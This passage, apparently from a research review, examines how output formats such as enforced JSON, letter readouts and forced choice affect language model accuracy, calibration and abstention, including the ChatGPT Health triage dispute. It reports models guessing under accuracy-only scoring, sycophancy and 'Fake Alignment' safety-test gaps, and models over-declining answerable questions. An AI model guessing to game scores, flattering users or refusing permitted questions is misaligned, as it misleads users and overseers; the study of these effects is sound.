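|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

The first loss is small, and the chapter describes the gpt-oss result as noisy. The Llama result is much harder to dismiss. It contrasts sharply with the 30-point gain that Nguyen and colleagues found for the slightly older Llama3-8B on questions from the same set.

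The two studies differ most in the score for requested JSON, which was 80.5% in one and 42.1% in the other. Nguyen and colleagues' scorer rejected about 40% of Llama's replies. A more lenient scorer would have given credit for many of these, so enforcing JSON would have fixed few replies and could have made some worse. For example, Nguyen and colleagues marked a reply wrong if the model worked through the problem in ordinary text before writing the JSON. Enforcing JSON from the first token prevents the model from doing this, so it has to fit its reasoning into a field or leave it out.

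This would explain a loss in Llama, but we can't confirm it because the chapter doesn't give the schema. The schema must have left some room for reasoning, since Qwen3-8B could hardly have got 94% of these questions right without any. Perhaps Qwen put its reasoning inside the JSON and Llama didn't.

### Small models and unreadable answers

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights. Each answered 1,000 short problems, including arithmetic, logic and keeping track of objects. The enforced schema had a single field for the answer. The table gives the averages:

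| Measure | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers, including those in invalid replies | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Ray emphasises the fall from 19.7% to 11.0%, but the 19.7% includes correct answers in broken JSON. Under the rule in Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, the average loss is only one point.

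Results varied widely between models around that average. Even under the strict rule, the two Qwen models lost 6 and 13 points, while SmolLM2 gained about 16. The scoring rule therefore explains much of the average loss but not the Qwen results.

Some of the rest probably comes from models losing the space to show their working. On the arithmetic problems, only a third of replies were valid when the format was requested but not enforced, and enforcing it cut accuracy from 32% to 5%. The models may have been writing out steps that the single answer field didn't allow. In a smaller test, four models scored 27% with an answer-only schema, 37% with a schema that included a reasoning field, and 41% when they solved the problem before formatting the answer. That test had only 20 examples per type of problem, so the exact figures are uncertain.

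Enforcement turned most of the invalid replies into valid but wrong ones, as it did with the 3 in the π example. Software that uses the output can detect broken JSON and try again, but it can't detect a wrong number in a valid field.

### Losses on replies that were already valid

If a model's replies are already valid, blocking invalid tokens should have no effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found this in tests of function calls, which name a piece of software to run and supply its inputs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always wrote valid calls without enforcement, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. The same Llama model lost 25 points on arithmetic. With enforcement, Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls rose from 84.5% to 100%, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 57.5%.

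One of Ray's results doesn't fit this pattern. He asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. Every reply was valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case the user wanted a 30-minute meeting and the model scheduled 180 minutes. Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong.

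Blocking alone can't explain the loss that Ray attributes to the enforced schema. Something else must have differed between the two conditions, possibly the prompt. The template in Ray's appendix names the calendar tool but none of the input fields, yet the unenforced replies all used the required field names, so the model was presumably given more than the template. It is unclear whether it was given the same text in both conditions.

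The software that enforces the schema is another possible cause. Geng and colleagues say an engine has "true coverage" of a schema if it allows every output the schema permits and no others. An engine can accept a schema but fall short of this by being too strict. JSON fields can usually come in any order, but some engines require the order in the schema. Ray's schema puts the duration after the date and start time, while the request mentions it first. If the engine forced the model to change its order, the model would write the duration after different text. An error in how the engine handles numbers could also explain why nearly all the failures were in one numeric field.

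Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, found a similar puzzle in a much larger model. He compared JSON with TOON, a more compact notation, by having 21 models convert short descriptions of orders, invoices and similar records into data. The prompt was the same whether JSON was only requested or also enforced, and the temperature was 0. With enforcement, Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt accuracy fell from 92.5% to 35.0%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rose from 0% to 75%. The task is mostly copying, so lost reasoning is unlikely to explain the fall.

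Matveev suggests that the constraints steered Hermes away from the replies it would otherwise have given. With near-greedy decoding, this could happen only if those replies broke the enforced grammar but still passed his checks. For example, a reply with a code block around the JSON would do both if the checker removed the code block. Differences in how the hosting service ran the two modes could also explain the result.

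Each model converted only four records, ten times each, so a few changed replies could move its score a long way. Most models' scores changed little. Across all 21 models, enforcement lowered average first-attempt accuracy from 71% to 70%. Matveev then let the models correct their errors up to three times. He concludes that requested JSON had the best final accuracy, but his averages for the four records are 78% for requested JSON and 82% for enforced JSON.

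## Confidence, calibration and the option to abstain

When software can't tell a well-formatted wrong answer from a right one, a confidence measure could help by letting it pass doubtful answers to a person. But confidence also depends on the answer format, and many formats give the model no way to decline to answer.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort n answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each:

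ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared difference between each answer's confidence c and its outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / n) Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right (the numbers are invented):

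| Model's confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on five answers (three right), 60% on the other five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 70% on the six right answers, 30% on the four wrong ones | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1 |

In the second row, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3 for half the answers and matches it for the rest, so the ECE is 0.15. The first model has an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The third has the worst ECE, even though a 50% confidence cut-off would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

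### Three sources of confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, such as the letter B. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question several times in free text and count how often the answers agree.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer, with a day and month, only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, though any one of them alone would have looked like an ordinary fact. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that incompatible answers like these suggest that a model has no stable belief to report.

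Measuring confidence by agreement between replies requires several replies, but it works with any model. Token probabilities are often unavailable. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's service supplied them for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, while the services for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and several reasoning models didn't supply any. Most research on token confidence therefore uses open models.

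### What rescaling over the letters hides

The usual multiple-choice readout takes the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply and rescales them, as the Redefine scorer does with 3 and 4. Suppose a model's probabilities are as follows (also invented):

| | A | B | C | D | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
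| Rescaled over the letters | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | None |

The four letters add up to 0.50, so rescaling doubles each of them, and the model appears to choose A with 60% confidence.

After rescaling, the readout records A at 60% however the other text continues, so it can hide a preference for another answer or a tendency to abstain. If the other text always began "The answer is" and ended with B, the model would give B 60% of the time and A only 30%. If it always began "I don't know", the model would abstain half the time.

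Wang, Ma and colleagues (*My Answer is C*, 2024) measured how often this readout disagrees with what models write. They tested six chat models on MMLU and on survey questions about public issues, and used trained classifiers to identify the option chosen in each written reply. On the survey questions, the mismatch reached 66% for the smallest Llama 2 model and fell to 13% for the largest.

The survey questions included a "Refused" option, so the models could decline by choosing it. Even so, refusals caused much of the mismatch, presumably because models declined in a sentence that didn't start with that option's letter. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer up to 51% of the questions.

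Accuracy scores can hide most of this disagreement. On MMLU, the same model's written and first-token answers differed on 51% of questions, but their accuracy differed by only about six points (41.0% for written answers and 34.9% for first-token answers). The example in the prompt also affected the answers. When it ended in "Answer: C", about 85% of the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answers to the survey were C, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU.

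The problem persisted in newer models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often the most probable first token was a valid answer letter. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, it was valid on only 9.5% of questions. The rescaled readout still gave an accuracy of 63.1%, which didn't reveal that the model was usually about to write something other than an answer letter.

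They then started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and let the model continue. The share of valid letters rose to 99.3%, and accuracy from the rescaled readout rose to 68.4%. A variant of ECE fell for all four models on all four tests, including a drop from 0.206 to 0.129 for Llama on MMLU. But for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the share of valid letters on MMLU rose from 10.7% to only 41.2%.

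In none of these questions did the prompt contradict a memorised answer. In questions where it does, the added phrase could itself change the result, as changes in wording did in the tests on capitals.

Further training can break the letter readout while leaving a model able to pick out the right answer. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen3 model on web pages that individual people had visited. The letter readout then fell to chance on a set of control questions with four options. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' full text instead, the same copies got 70% to 72% right, up from 50% before the training.

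### Multiple-choice calibration since 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter, the largest models' letter probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

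Showing the options matters because free text divides the probability of one answer among its possible wordings. Even if nearly all of a model's answers to "Who was the first US president?" would name Washington, the model might give "Washington" a low probability because it might write "George Washington" instead. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by having the model write an answer and then label it true or false, which turned free text into a two-option choice.

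Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect good calibration before post-training. If a model put too much probability on its more likely outputs, scaling those probabilities down would lower the error that pretraining minimises, so training should already have removed any such simple bias. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

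The effect of post-training may partly be just to sharpen a model's probabilities, as lowering the temperature does. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. This adjustment can correct a model's confidence, but it doesn't change which option is most probable, so any wrong answers stay wrong.

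Calibration varies widely among later models. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer MMLU with only a letter in a fixed template. The ECE ranged from 0.11 for two Llama models to 0.31 for Mistral-7B, and was 0.13 for GPT-4o.

In the 2022 tests, replacing an option with "none of the above" made the Anthropic models less accurate and less well calibrated. In calculations, a model could choose this option when its result isn't listed, instead of picking the nearest value as in the tests by Ran and colleagues, but it may not use the option well. The option also isn't a way to abstain, since choosing it means claiming that every other option is wrong.

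### The same answer with different confidence

Comparing confidence across formats is difficult because a new format often changes the answer too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, avoided this by keeping the answers fixed. Five open models first gave short free-text answers to four sets of questions and stated how likely each was to be right. The researchers then put the same answers after different prompts and measured the probability of their tokens:

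| Prompt before the fixed answer | Average token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 15% | 0.57 |
| Request for a short answer and nothing else | 56% | 0.72 |
| Request for a short answer and a probability (the original prompt) | 73% | 0.76 |

A format request raised confidence in the same words from 15% to 56%, averaged over 20 combinations of model and question set. This is probably because a model given only the question would often write a full sentence, so a bare name is an unlikely start even if the model can answer correctly. The request rules out the full sentence. It also made confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so it did more than rescale the confidence scores.

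The average ECE was almost the same after the first prompt (0.309) as after the last (0.308), but the miscalibration was in opposite directions. Confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt.

Kim and Kang also asked two of the question sets, SciQ and MMLU, as multiple choice, and measured how far a change of prompt moved the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence. With free text, going from the bare question to the original prompt moved the difference by 0.287 on average over all four sets. With options, the equivalent change moved it by only 0.071, mostly because of one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The multiple-choice baseline prompt already asked for only a letter, which may explain some of this apparent stability. Starting from a similar request in free text, the change was 0.113.

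Stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.433, and barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the answer and asked only for a probability, models rated the standard correct answer only 5.6 points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 22% of pairs, they rated the wrong answer higher. On questions that a model had got wrong, it was about as confident in its own answer as in the correct one.

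Rewording a correct answer changed stated confidence too. On trivia questions that accept several names for the same thing, using the standard name instead of the first listed alternative raised confidence by 11 points.

### Reasoning before the confidence

Kim and Kang's models didn't reason before answering. When models do, the effect of reasoning on calibration seems to depend on which kind of confidence researchers measure.

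In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) found that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral strongly overstated their confidence on logic questions and statistical puzzles. Asking the models to reconsider often lowered their overall accuracy.

Models trained for extended reasoning state their confidence more accurately than other models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with counterparts that don't use extended reasoning, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as they reasoned. The researchers attribute this to behaviours such as trying alternatives and backtracking. The other models' calibration also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

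Fu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for letter probabilities. They had ordinary models answer MMLU either at once or after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but it also raised the probability of the chosen letter, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. The table gives the ECE for five of the seven models:

| Model | At once | After reasoning | At once, same answer both times | After reasoning, same answer both times |
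|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The last two columns cover only questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. On these questions, ECE was higher with reasoning for all seven models. Accuracy is identical by construction, so the increase must come from the change in confidence. Over all questions, ECE fell for the two GPT models, which also had better Brier scores after reasoning.

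Even bad reasoning can raise a model's confidence. One question was which of four conditions is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrongly reasoned that all four were symptoms. It still chose the correct option, with about 10 points more confidence than when it had answered without reasoning first.

The averaging formula from the section on short answers helps to explain this. After reasoning, the letter's probability is p(y | x, r), which depends on the one trace r that the model wrote and leaves out the uncertainty over which trace it would write. In that section's invented π example, the model reached the memorised 3 in only about 15% of attempts, but after a trace that recited 3.14159, the probability of 3 was close to 1.

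Asking the question many times would reveal the uncertainty, because most of the replies would be 4. A stated percentage could also reveal it, if the model's reasoning considered both values and the percentage reflected that. This may be why Yoon and colleagues found an improvement and Fu and colleagues found a decline, though the studies also used different models. These studies do not settle how format affects calibration in general, because Fu and colleagues varied the reasoning only within multiple choice, and Kim and Kang varied the format without reasoning.

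### How scoring rewards guessing

Even when a model's confidence is well calibrated, abstaining can't raise its score unless the test rewards it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that the model's best guess is right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. A blind guess among four options, for example, earns a quarter of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under any scoring of this kind, guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

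A review of ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fairly good reply containing false statements.

Scoring by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models answer wrongly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On this test, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A ranking by accuracy therefore puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

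A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If each error costs L points, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. With four options and a penalty of one third, a blind guess scores zero on average.

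Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use a penalty of this kind in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring keeps models guessing because developers choose training methods that raise scores. The survey of benchmarks supports the claim that this scoring creates an incentive to guess, but it is harder to establish how much of the guessing that incentive causes.

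### Tests that restore abstention

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how its answers will be scored. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this with four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They told the models that abstaining would earn partial credit, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors.

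The models abstained more often as the credit for abstaining increased. With the equivalent of a one-point penalty, telling the models the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Instructions could also discourage abstention. When Claude Opus 4.5 was told that only correct answers would earn credit, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Its accuracy under the usual prompt had understated what it could answer, because it had abstained on many questions.

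All four models remained overconfident when the stakes were higher. With penalties equivalent to 3 or 9, their average scores were negative, so they would have done better by never answering.

The researchers also tested an agreement check, in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two free-text replies were consistent and abstained if they weren't. The table gives results in per cent for prompts that didn't mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores, since the score with a one-point penalty is the share right minus the share wrong.

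| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third from Claude. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

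This check wouldn't catch a model that consistently gave a memorised answer. If a prompt redefined π as 462 and both replies were 3, they would agree and the answer would pass. Abstaining on conflict questions can lower a model's anchoring rate without increasing its correct answers, so a study needs to report abstentions separately, as Stringli and colleagues did with refusals.

Instructions to abstain can also make models too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested older GPT models on 50 questions, some of which they should have declined. When told to abstain if evidence was missing, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all of those, but also 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered some questions when the evidence conflicted.

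Training can change the incentive directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives the answer "I don't know" its own reward. Moderate rewards for this answer substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

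## Forced choice in medical, safety and values testing

Tests of medical advice, safety and opinions often allow only a few fixed answers. These can leave out useful responses, such as "I don't know", advice that depends on what happens next ("go to hospital if your breathing gets worse"), or a balanced view of a political question. Researchers disagree about how much this restriction distorts the results. The most detailed dispute concerns ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions.

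### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage recommendations, which are its advice on how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood tests, which made 60 vignettes. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something like insurance made it hard to get care.

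This produced 960 replies. Three physicians had set the correct level for each vignette on a four-point scale: monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). Half the vignettes had two acceptable levels.

The most worrying result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, choosing a less urgent level than D. That is 33 of 64 replies, and they all came from four vignettes about two conditions. One was an asthma attack. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the number of under-triaged replies for each, and for four more emergencies that the researchers added later:

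| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% is therefore mostly a result about asthma. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer argued that the product seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also pointed out that most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers, so the study didn't amount to 960 separate tests.

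The prompt required an explanation of up to 150 words, then one letter, then a confidence percentage. It also required the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. This was a forced choice but not a short-answer format, since the model could reason before it chose.

The explanations suggest that the letters weren't the only problem. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. That looks like a mistaken clinical judgement written out in prose, although the model was already required to pick a letter when it wrote the explanation.

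Its stated confidence didn't help to identify the errors. It averaged 79% for correct replies and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which also asked for a letter and a confidence rating, found 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbots had rated their confidence as high in all of them.

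### Objections to the format

The reviewer had also objected to the forced choice before publication, and suggested letting the model answer openly and then mapping its replies to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that they had chosen the format because it made the scoring reproducible and less subjective. They had not tried any other wording of the prompt. They added a limitation to the paper, acknowledging that open-ended conversation might produce more hedged advice with several contingencies. They don't appear to have replied publicly to the replications that followed.

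OpenAI made a related objection. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions, and that the company hadn't designed it to give a single triage recommendation from one prompt.

### The asthma case that went from 0% to 100%

The main replication is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). The first version, from March 2026, had "not model capability" in its title, but the researchers narrowed the claim after a second experiment.

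In the first experiment, five models answered 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. With the original study's restrictions, they chose the right level 63.6% of the time. With an ordinary patient's message and no restrictions, they chose it 70.1% of the time, which the paper reports as a gain of 6.4 points.

Several things besides forced choice changed, so this gain doesn't isolate its effect. The natural version also dropped the system prompt (general instructions that come before the user's message), the ban on clarifying questions, the instruction to use only the message, and the request for a confidence rating. A program scored the letter answers, while two of the five models under test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the free text.

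A narrower comparison used one scenario, an asthma attack, and changed only the output format and how the answer was scored. Each model answered 25 times in each format:

| Model | Emergency care, forced letter | Emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
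| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Lost reasoning probably doesn't explain the failures, since the three models that failed were the ones using extended thinking. The other restrictions don't explain them either. In a smaller test on asthma and DKA, GPT-5.2 got all 10 right in free text but only 5 of 10 with the basic structured prompt. Its score stayed at 5 when the researchers added a word limit, a ban on questions or an instruction to use only the message.

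So the format can completely change a model's score on a particular case, but this case was not one of the original study's vignettes, and the researchers chose it because it accounted for most of the under-triaged emergencies in their first experiment. By contrast, on the original study's asthma vignette without test results, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions when it had to answer with a letter. When the researchers removed the restrictions for one of those versions, it recommended less urgent care in both of its replies.

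These prompts don't override a memorised answer, so the asthma result isn't a return to the prior of the kind seen with the π question. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that models favour middle levels of urgency because extreme cases are rare in their training text. That would be a kind of prior, but neither study tested this explanation.

### The original vignettes in several formats

The second experiment is a better test of the original study because it used all 60 of that study's vignettes. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each vignette in several formats. For two of these formats, a language model rewrote the vignettes in words a patient might use, and the rewrites were meant to keep the facts the same. A physician checked them, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

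| Message | Required answer | Accepted level | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The last two rows use the same messages, and here the forced letter did better than free text. A fourth format kept the original wording but removed the restrictions and the request for a letter. Its accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 81.4% for the matching replies to the full prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

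The 50% figure depends heavily on how the judges scored advice to see someone the same day. Every free-text reply that they counted as an under-triaged emergency gave this advice. The scale has no level for it, as it goes straight from "now" (D) to "within 24 to 48 hours" (C). The judges scored these replies as C. If they had scored them as D, the under-triage rate would have been zero.

When a model has to answer with a letter, it does this rounding itself. The models chose D in 79% of their letter-only replies to the four emergency vignettes, while the judges gave D to only half of the free-text replies. The models may also have given different advice in the two formats, since the researchers collected separate replies for each. But a missing category would explain the results well, and the free-text format didn't add one because the judges still had only four levels to choose from.

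The scale also has no place for conditional advice. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text replies made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report, and a third asked the patient a question. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, has a separate category for replies with no explicit recommendation, which held only 1% to 4% of replies. That category covers vague replies but not conditional ones, because a reply that recommends one thing now and another if the symptoms get worse does contain a recommendation.

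Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a physician review 24 free-text replies, chosen to include many on which the judges disagreed. The physician rated 20 of 23 as safe. For each of 15 disputed replies, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended. But the level the physician considered appropriate matched the original answer key in only 6 of these 15. Some of the measured errors may therefore reflect disagreement between doctors.

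### Testing other models in place of the product

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. According to the original study's log, the product was running on a version of gpt-5-mini with thinking, which the replication didn't include. The replication can therefore show that triage scores depend on the format in comparable models, but not what ChatGPT Health would have told the asthma patient in free text.

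The replication's 17% isn't directly comparable with the original 52% either, because the second experiment used only the basic version of each vignette. In that version, the patient is a white man, nobody has played down his symptoms and nothing makes it hard for him to get care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their figure with ChatGPT Health's result on the same four basic versions, which was one error in four, or 25%.

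But those four replies are a poor guide to the product's behaviour. On the asthma vignette without test results, ChatGPT Health chose D for the basic version and C for all 15 others. A replication that uses only the basic version omits nearly all the prompts on which the product failed. The variations can also affect other models' answers. On the DKA vignette without test results, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a reassuring remark from family or friends, but in only one of the eight that included such a remark.

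One of the original findings has little to do with the forced choice. ChatGPT Health can show a crisis helpline banner when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, but it did so for only 4 of 14 vignettes about such thoughts. In one case, the banner disappeared when the prompt included normal test results. The banner is part of the product, so testing the underlying models can't confirm or refute this finding.

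### Looking inside smaller models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same 60 vignettes, with earlier versions of the rewrites. For messages in a patient's words, answering in free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55% to 72% but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's from 82% to 72%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by about 7 points, which could be due to chance.

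The smaller Gemma's poor multiple-choice score came largely from how the letters were assigned to the options. In 14 cases, the model answered correctly in free text but chose the wrong letter, usually the one for "in the next few weeks" when the patient should have seen a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Reassigning the letters raised the multiple-choice score to 70%.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell from the models' activations whether a case was an emergency. On the tokens describing the case, the classifiers were almost perfect in both formats, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Some similarity between the formats was inevitable, because the options came after the description and a token's activations can't depend on later text.

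At the last token before the answer, AUROC fell to about 0.87 in the smaller Gemma, 0.8 in the larger one and chance in Qwen. The researchers argue that the format has its effect at this stage, when the model turns its reading of the case into an answer. But AUROC fell about as much before free-text answers as before letters, so the fall alone can't explain why the formats gave different results. Altering the parts of the smaller Gemma most associated with the format changed at most 2 of its 60 choices.

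### Safety tests with and without options

Similar doubts about safety tests go back at least to *Fake Alignment* (2023), by Yixu Wang, Yan Teng and colleagues. They found that models which replied safely to open questions often did much worse when they had to pick the safe option from a list. They argued that safety training had taught the models what a safe reply usually looks like, but not how to recognise one among several options.

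Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied the format together with the software around the model. Such software, called a scaffold, may call a model several times and combine the results. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 replies. He then ran a smaller experiment on format, in which five models answered 220 questions with and without options. The table gives the percentage of answers counted as safe or correct:

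| Test | Questions | With options | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (going along with a user's opinion) | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Giving the models answer options raised their scores on exam questions, as in the tests described earlier, but lowered them on all three safety tests. Gringras warns that these differences don't show a change in how safe the models are. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring. Some of the tests also had very few questions.

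On TruthfulQA and BBQ, the drop could partly come from models falling back on what they learned in training. The wrong options in TruthfulQA are mostly popular misconceptions, which appear many times in training data. Some BBQ questions give too little information to identify who did something, so the right answer is "unknown", which the multiple-choice version includes as an option. A model that picks a person instead may be relying on a stereotype. But the format experiment reports only how many answers were safe or correct, so we can't tell whether the extra errors were stereotyped.

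### Separating the scaffold from the format

Two of the scaffolds had little effect on average, each lowering the overall safety score by 0.8 points. One let the model reason in a loop and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It split a question into parts, answered each part in a separate call to the model, and combined the results in a final call.

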